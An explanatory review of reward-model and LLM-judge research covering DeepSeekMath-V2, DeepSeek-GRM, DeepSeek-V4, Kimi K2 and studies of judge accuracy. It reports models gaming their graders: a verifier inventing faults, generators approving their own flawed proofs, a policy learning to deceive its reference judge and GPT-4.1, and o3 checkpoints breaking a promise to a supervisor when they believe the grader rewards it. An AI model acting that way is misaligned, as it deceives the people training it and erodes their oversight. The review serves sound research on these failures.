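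DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data. For mathematical proofs, it took the data and the reward method from a project it had published in November 2025.

### Grading proofs and checking the grades

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write and judge proofs in ordinary language. Models trained only on final answers tended to accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

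The researchers began with the judge, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then give its own score, s′. If the expert's score was s, the reward was

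R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the output followed the required format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof assumes the statement it is meant to prove, and an expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but reports a sign error that isn't there, receives the full reward.

To close the loophole, the researchers added what they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, checking whether the faults it named were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades, also by writing an analysis first. The verifier's reward then became

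R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_format is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The invented sign error would now earn nothing if the meta-verifier recognised it. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured that quality, though, and the verifier had trained to please it, so some of the increase may not be real.

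Next, the researchers trained a proof generator, using the verifier as its reward model. They found that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score now measures how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the grade for the generator's written self-assessment. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case.

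| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets some reward for reporting that a proof has failed, but much less than for finding a correct one. It gets the most reward by fixing every fault it can find and then reporting any that remain.

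As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof. If a single run has a 20% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, eight independent runs have an 83% chance of detecting it at least once. More runs also produce more false alarms, so several meta-verification runs voted on each analysis that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score passed the vote. If no reported fault passed the vote, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling.

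The final model both wrote proofs and checked them. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are stronger evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, because the verifier graded that comparison and may have favoured a model that had trained against it.

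### Meta-verification and the meta reward model

Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement by DeepSeek-GRM had picked the answer labelled as best. When DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers 32 times, a program keeps the 16 judgements that the meta reward model rates highest and adds up the scores they give each answer. This raised DeepSeek-GRM's average benchmark score to 72.8, from 71.0 when the program added up the scores from all 32 judgements.

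Meta-verification most resembles the meta reward model in DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling, where it also filters out bad judgements before a program combines the rest. But the meta-verifier learned from experts who had checked the reasons behind judgements, while the meta reward model learned only from whether the final choice was right, so its training data counted a lucky guess as a good judgement. The meta-verifier also writes an analysis, whereas the meta reward model outputs only a number. Shao and colleagues used meta-verification to train the verifier and the generator, while the meta reward model only selects among finished judgements.

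Shirong Ma co-wrote both papers. Shao and colleagues call their verifier a generative reward model but do not cite the DeepSeek-GRM paper or mention its meta reward model. One project may have influenced the other, though a team that noticed its verifier inventing faults could easily have thought of a second check on its own.

### The policy as its own judge in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek prepared training data guided by rubrics and replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's work. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so reinforcement learning trains the same network to do tasks and to judge them. Yuan and colleagues also used a policy as its own judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, but did not train the judge further after the start.

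The judge affects the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and used reward models only at this stage. It then replaced V3.2's combined reinforcement learning stage with distillation, which minimises

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. No reward model scores the answers at this stage, so the final model cannot learn new ways to exploit one. It can still copy any that a specialist has learned.

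DeepSeek lists two advantages of using one model as both policy and judge. The judge can use the model's full reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says produces "highly robust scoring". The method also needs few human annotations, because the model can generalise from a small, varied set.

Both advantages are plausible, but the passage doesn't support them with a comparison to a scalar reward model trained for the same tasks. It also doesn't report the judge's accuracy, the number of annotations, or how DeepSeek rewarded the judge while training it. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of Chinese business and everyday writing, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62.7% of 3,170 tasks and lost on 34.1%. That is a good result on work that is hard to verify, but it reflects everything that went into V4, including a larger base model and new data.

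### The risk of grading one's own work

If a policy that grades its own answers has learned something false, it may write the falsehood in an answer and then accept it when judging. A separate reward model can make the same error, especially if it comes from the same base model, but this is more likely when the policy and the judge share every parameter.

Training both roles together could also reinforce a bias. If the judge gives higher scores to confident phrasing, the policy will learn to write more confidently, and the judge will keep rewarding it. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels an equal rise in all scores but not higher scores for one style. Only evidence from outside the model, such as human labels or checkable tasks, can expose the bias.

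In DeepSeek's work on proofs, the generator tended to approve its own flawed proofs, as critics would expect. Yet after training, a single model could write and assess proofs well enough that its best ones satisfied human experts. That training relied on experts' grades for both the proofs and the analyses of them. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, but there is no similar agreement about what makes a short story good.

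A judge that shares the policy's parameters changes along with the policy, while a separate reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. Sharing parameters also means that developers do not need to store and train a second large model.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had described a similar arrangement nine months before V4, with an explicit attempt to keep the judge accurate. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and then, acting as a critic, ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It uses three kinds of rubric:

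- Core rubrics express the general values that Moonshot wants its assistant to have.
- Prescriptive rubrics aim to prevent reward hacking.
- Rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, and the critic may weigh the rest against its own judgement. Moonshot first trained the critic to judge using a mix of public and in-house preference data.

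During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. A program checked those answers, so the critic's training signal did not depend on its own judgements. Moonshot hoped the critic's improvement on these tasks would carry over to subjective ones.

The description of the method includes no test of this transfer, and the results of JudgeLRM and RM-R1 suggest that skill at judging maths does not necessarily carry over to everyday requests. Updating the critic on maths and code should help it detect a calculation error in an essay, but may do little to correct a preference for flowery prose.

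Alongside self-critique, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences with factual claims that the provided material did not support. For complicated instructions, it added a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

### Descent and resemblance

*DeepSeek-GRM* suggested using generative reward models in online reinforcement learning as future work, and DeepSeek later did this. Five of the paper's eight authors (Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu, Shirong Ma, Chong Ruan and Yu Wu) are also among the more than 200 researchers and engineers listed in *DeepSeek-V4*. They could therefore have influenced V4, but because the list is so long, their inclusion is only weak evidence that they designed its rewards.

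| System | Source of the criteria | Form of the judgement | Policy and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, April 2025 | The judge, for each request | Scores from 1 to 10, added over several runs | Separate |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | General rubrics and human-written ones for particular instructions | Comparisons in pairs | Same model |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | One rubric for all proofs | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Same model by the end |
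| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | A rubric for each prompt | Not published | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | Rubric-guided data | Not published | Same model |

Neither *DeepSeek-V3.2* nor *DeepSeek-V4* cites the DeepSeek-GRM paper. This does not rule out a connection, since companies do not cite every internal influence. But both reports cite DeepSeekMath-V2, and V3.2-Speciale's use of DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method is documented.

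The features that the later models clearly share with DeepSeek-GRM are also poor evidence that they derive from it, because other systems had them too. DeepSeek already described V3 as a generative reward model, and used its votes in training, four months before the DeepSeek-GRM paper appeared. Rubrics for individual prompts were spreading through the field in 2025. DeepSeek-GRM's more distinctive features were principles that the judge writes for each request, scores added over several runs, and a meta reward model that filters those runs. DeepSeek mentions none of these in its descriptions of the rewards for V3.2 and V4.

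V4 is closer to Kimi K2 than to DeepSeek-GRM in using the policy as its own judge. This too is only a resemblance, since *DeepSeek-V4* cites Moonshot's report as an example of progress in open models, not as a source for its reward method.

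## Whether more accurate judges train better models

Most published comparisons of reward models, including DeepSeek-GRM's, measure accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. Several groups have also measured how well a policy performs after training against a given judge, and found that the judge's accuracy does not reliably predict this.

### What accuracy on fixed pairs leaves out

During RLHF, a reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which change as the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues, points out that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ substantially from the policy's.

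Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores. Suppose four answers to a prompt deserve 8, 7, 3 and 2, and a judge gives them 9, 4, 3 and 2. The judge ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But its average score is 4.5, so GRPO gives the second answer a negative advantage and makes it less likely, even though it deserves a score well above average. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project, AgentOmnia, whose tests for this kind of error expose some reward models that look adequate on aggregate scores. Malik and colleagues cite another result from Razin's team, that training also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

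It matters, too, which pairs a judge gets wrong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show this for DPO. Let m be how much further the policy has moved from the reference model towards the better answer than towards the worse one. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(λm), a wrong label gives −log σ(−λm), and the gradients differ by

∇loss_wrong − ∇loss_right = λ∇m

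The direction of ∇m depends on the pair, so mistakes on unrelated pairs push the policy in different directions and may partly cancel out. If the mistakes all favour flowery prose, their effects add up. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore train quite different policies.

### Early comparisons with training results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of the training labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

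(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is a policy's average score under the standard, π₀ is the policy before training, π is the policy trained against the substitute, and π* is the policy trained against the standard. If π₀, π and π* score 2, 5 and 6, the result is 0.75.

Substitute reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench's pairs generally produced better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

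Drawing the test answers from the model to be optimised raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, so a reward model especially needs to judge those correctly. Using more answers per prompt also made the test more predictive, even with the same annotation budget.

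Frick and colleagues trained copies of one language model, each against a different reward model, and had Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular models.

RewardBench 2 predicts results better, at least for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on the benchmark with the models' results on other tasks, and found that the scores strongly predicted how well the models chose among finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

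### Reasoning judges and verdict-only judges

Raychev and colleagues carried out the most direct test for generative judges, using creative writing. Their data came from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs of stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the relabelled pairs.

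Half of these judges gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the reference judge's verdicts. The other half reasoned before giving a verdict and learned through GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict. The reasoning judge was more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the reasoning of a larger model raised it only to 64.7%.

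The researchers then trained policies with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The program discarded the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. Otherwise, DPO made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories for the reference judge to compare and calculated Elo ratings from its verdicts.

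The table shows how much higher the best rating was for the policy trained against a verdict-only judge than for the policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
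| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with a verdict-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, so the reference judge would prefer the verdict-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each policy came from a single training run, and another run might have ended differently.

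A separate comparison, with its own Elo scale, followed 4-billion-parameter policies and judges through training. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, even as its rating from that judge kept rising. The final figure is rather noisy, since the policy's Elo had been 577 only ten steps earlier. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of overoptimisation with scalar models. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

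More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. A reasoning judge was right on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, because GRPO rewards only the final verdict, a judge may learn reasoning that works on human-written stories but fails on the policy's. They did not test this explanation.

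### How far the creative-writing result goes

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. Raychev and colleagues present it as a comparison of two practical training recipes.

The reference is a language model that gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges that it does not share with the reasoning ones. That would inflate the ratings of policies trained with verdict-only judges. The researchers ran a small follow-up with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It preferred the story from the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The result is inconclusive, and the second judge came from the same model family and also gave only verdicts.

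High ratings did not guarantee varied writing either. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. No human raters compared the stories.

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale had reported what looks like the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained Qwen3 judges to score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the Qwen3 judges with GRPO. Every policy trained against a verdict-only judge ended up overoptimised, and larger judges only delayed the decline. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference judge's scores.

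But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from the most successful policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge. Its answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy was built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, yet it scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. Training with the reasoning judges had therefore made the policy better at getting high scores from language models.

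The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Meta and Yale reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference model's reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against those judges became overoptimised much as they had with verdict-only judges.

Neither study supports choosing a judge by its accuracy. In the Meta and Yale experiments, a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge agreed with the reference slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86), yet the policy trained with it scored far worse under that reference. Giving the larger judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 0.90 but did not prevent overoptimisation. The reference model's verdicts also proved exploitable, so Raychev's Elo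 ratings, which depend on a single model's verdicts too, may be unreliable.

### Errors that an average hides

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a judge's mistakes a policy carries over to new questions. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

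Scattered judging mistakes had little effect on new questions, although the policy memorised the wrong answers that the judge accepted. Mistakes about a whole category had a much larger effect. One set of 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the policy had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The policy was then tested on other former-state capitals that it could name before training, and it answered "I don't know" to 98% of them. When the researchers blocked that reply, it gave the right capital 94% of the time.

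To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the twelve verdicts by hand and left the rest unchanged. The policy refused 5% of questions about unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. These verdicts covered only 1.6% of the training questions, so they could hardly change the judge's overall accuracy. The policy's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem either. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges were uncertain in similar cases.

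Correct verdicts did not generalize much to new questions either. Rewards based on the answer key, or on verdicts from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, corrected only about one more answer per hundred than rewards for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own earlier answers. A reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, so it is a poor way to teach facts. The result may not apply to skills such as writing or reasoning, where a policy can learn a general method.

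Averages can also mislead developers who use judges to compare finished systems. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on six systems that answer questions about perovskite solar cells, most of them by retrieving documents first. One judge put a system's accuracy at 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%. But it had rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and the errors cancelled out:

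0.668 × 20.4% + 0.089 × 79.6% ≈ 20.7%

Without a reference answer, the gap between judged and true accuracy was much larger. In one case the judge accepted 46.6% of a system's wrong answers and estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4%. Some smaller judges wrongly ranked answering from memory above retrieval. Claude Opus, when given reference answers, ranked all six systems correctly. Reinforcement learning uses each verdict separately, so a judge whose errors cancel out on average could still train a policy badly.

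### Where better judges helped

Larger judges trained better policies in the creative-writing experiments, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. Across the settings in the table, each doubling of a judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, averaged over each policy's five best ratings. However, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

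*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a more limited benefit in mathematics. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems against eight judges that were not given the right answers. Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge.

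For example, the smaller policy began with 33% accuracy on new problems. After 150 training steps against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy fell to 9%, and the judge passed nearly all of the policy's wrong solutions. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, accuracy stayed at 33%, and the judge passed about half of the wrong solutions.

Training with the stronger judge prevented the damage but did not help the policy solve more problems. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. When Wang rewarded right answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The short training or the small policies may therefore have been part of the problem. Size alone also did not determine how robust a judge was, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families varied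 widely.

### Policies that side with the grader

A policy can also learn to do what it believes the grader will reward, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers intend, because a policy that follows the grader then behaves just like one that follows the developers. A more accurate judge would match the developers' intent more often, but would not show whether the policy was following the judge or the developers.

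The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

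They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader's preferences, such as which style of quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied.

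Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores on many tasks. They tested versions of o3 other than the released one. The documents described a grader for checkable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against a generative judge has a stronger or weaker effect.
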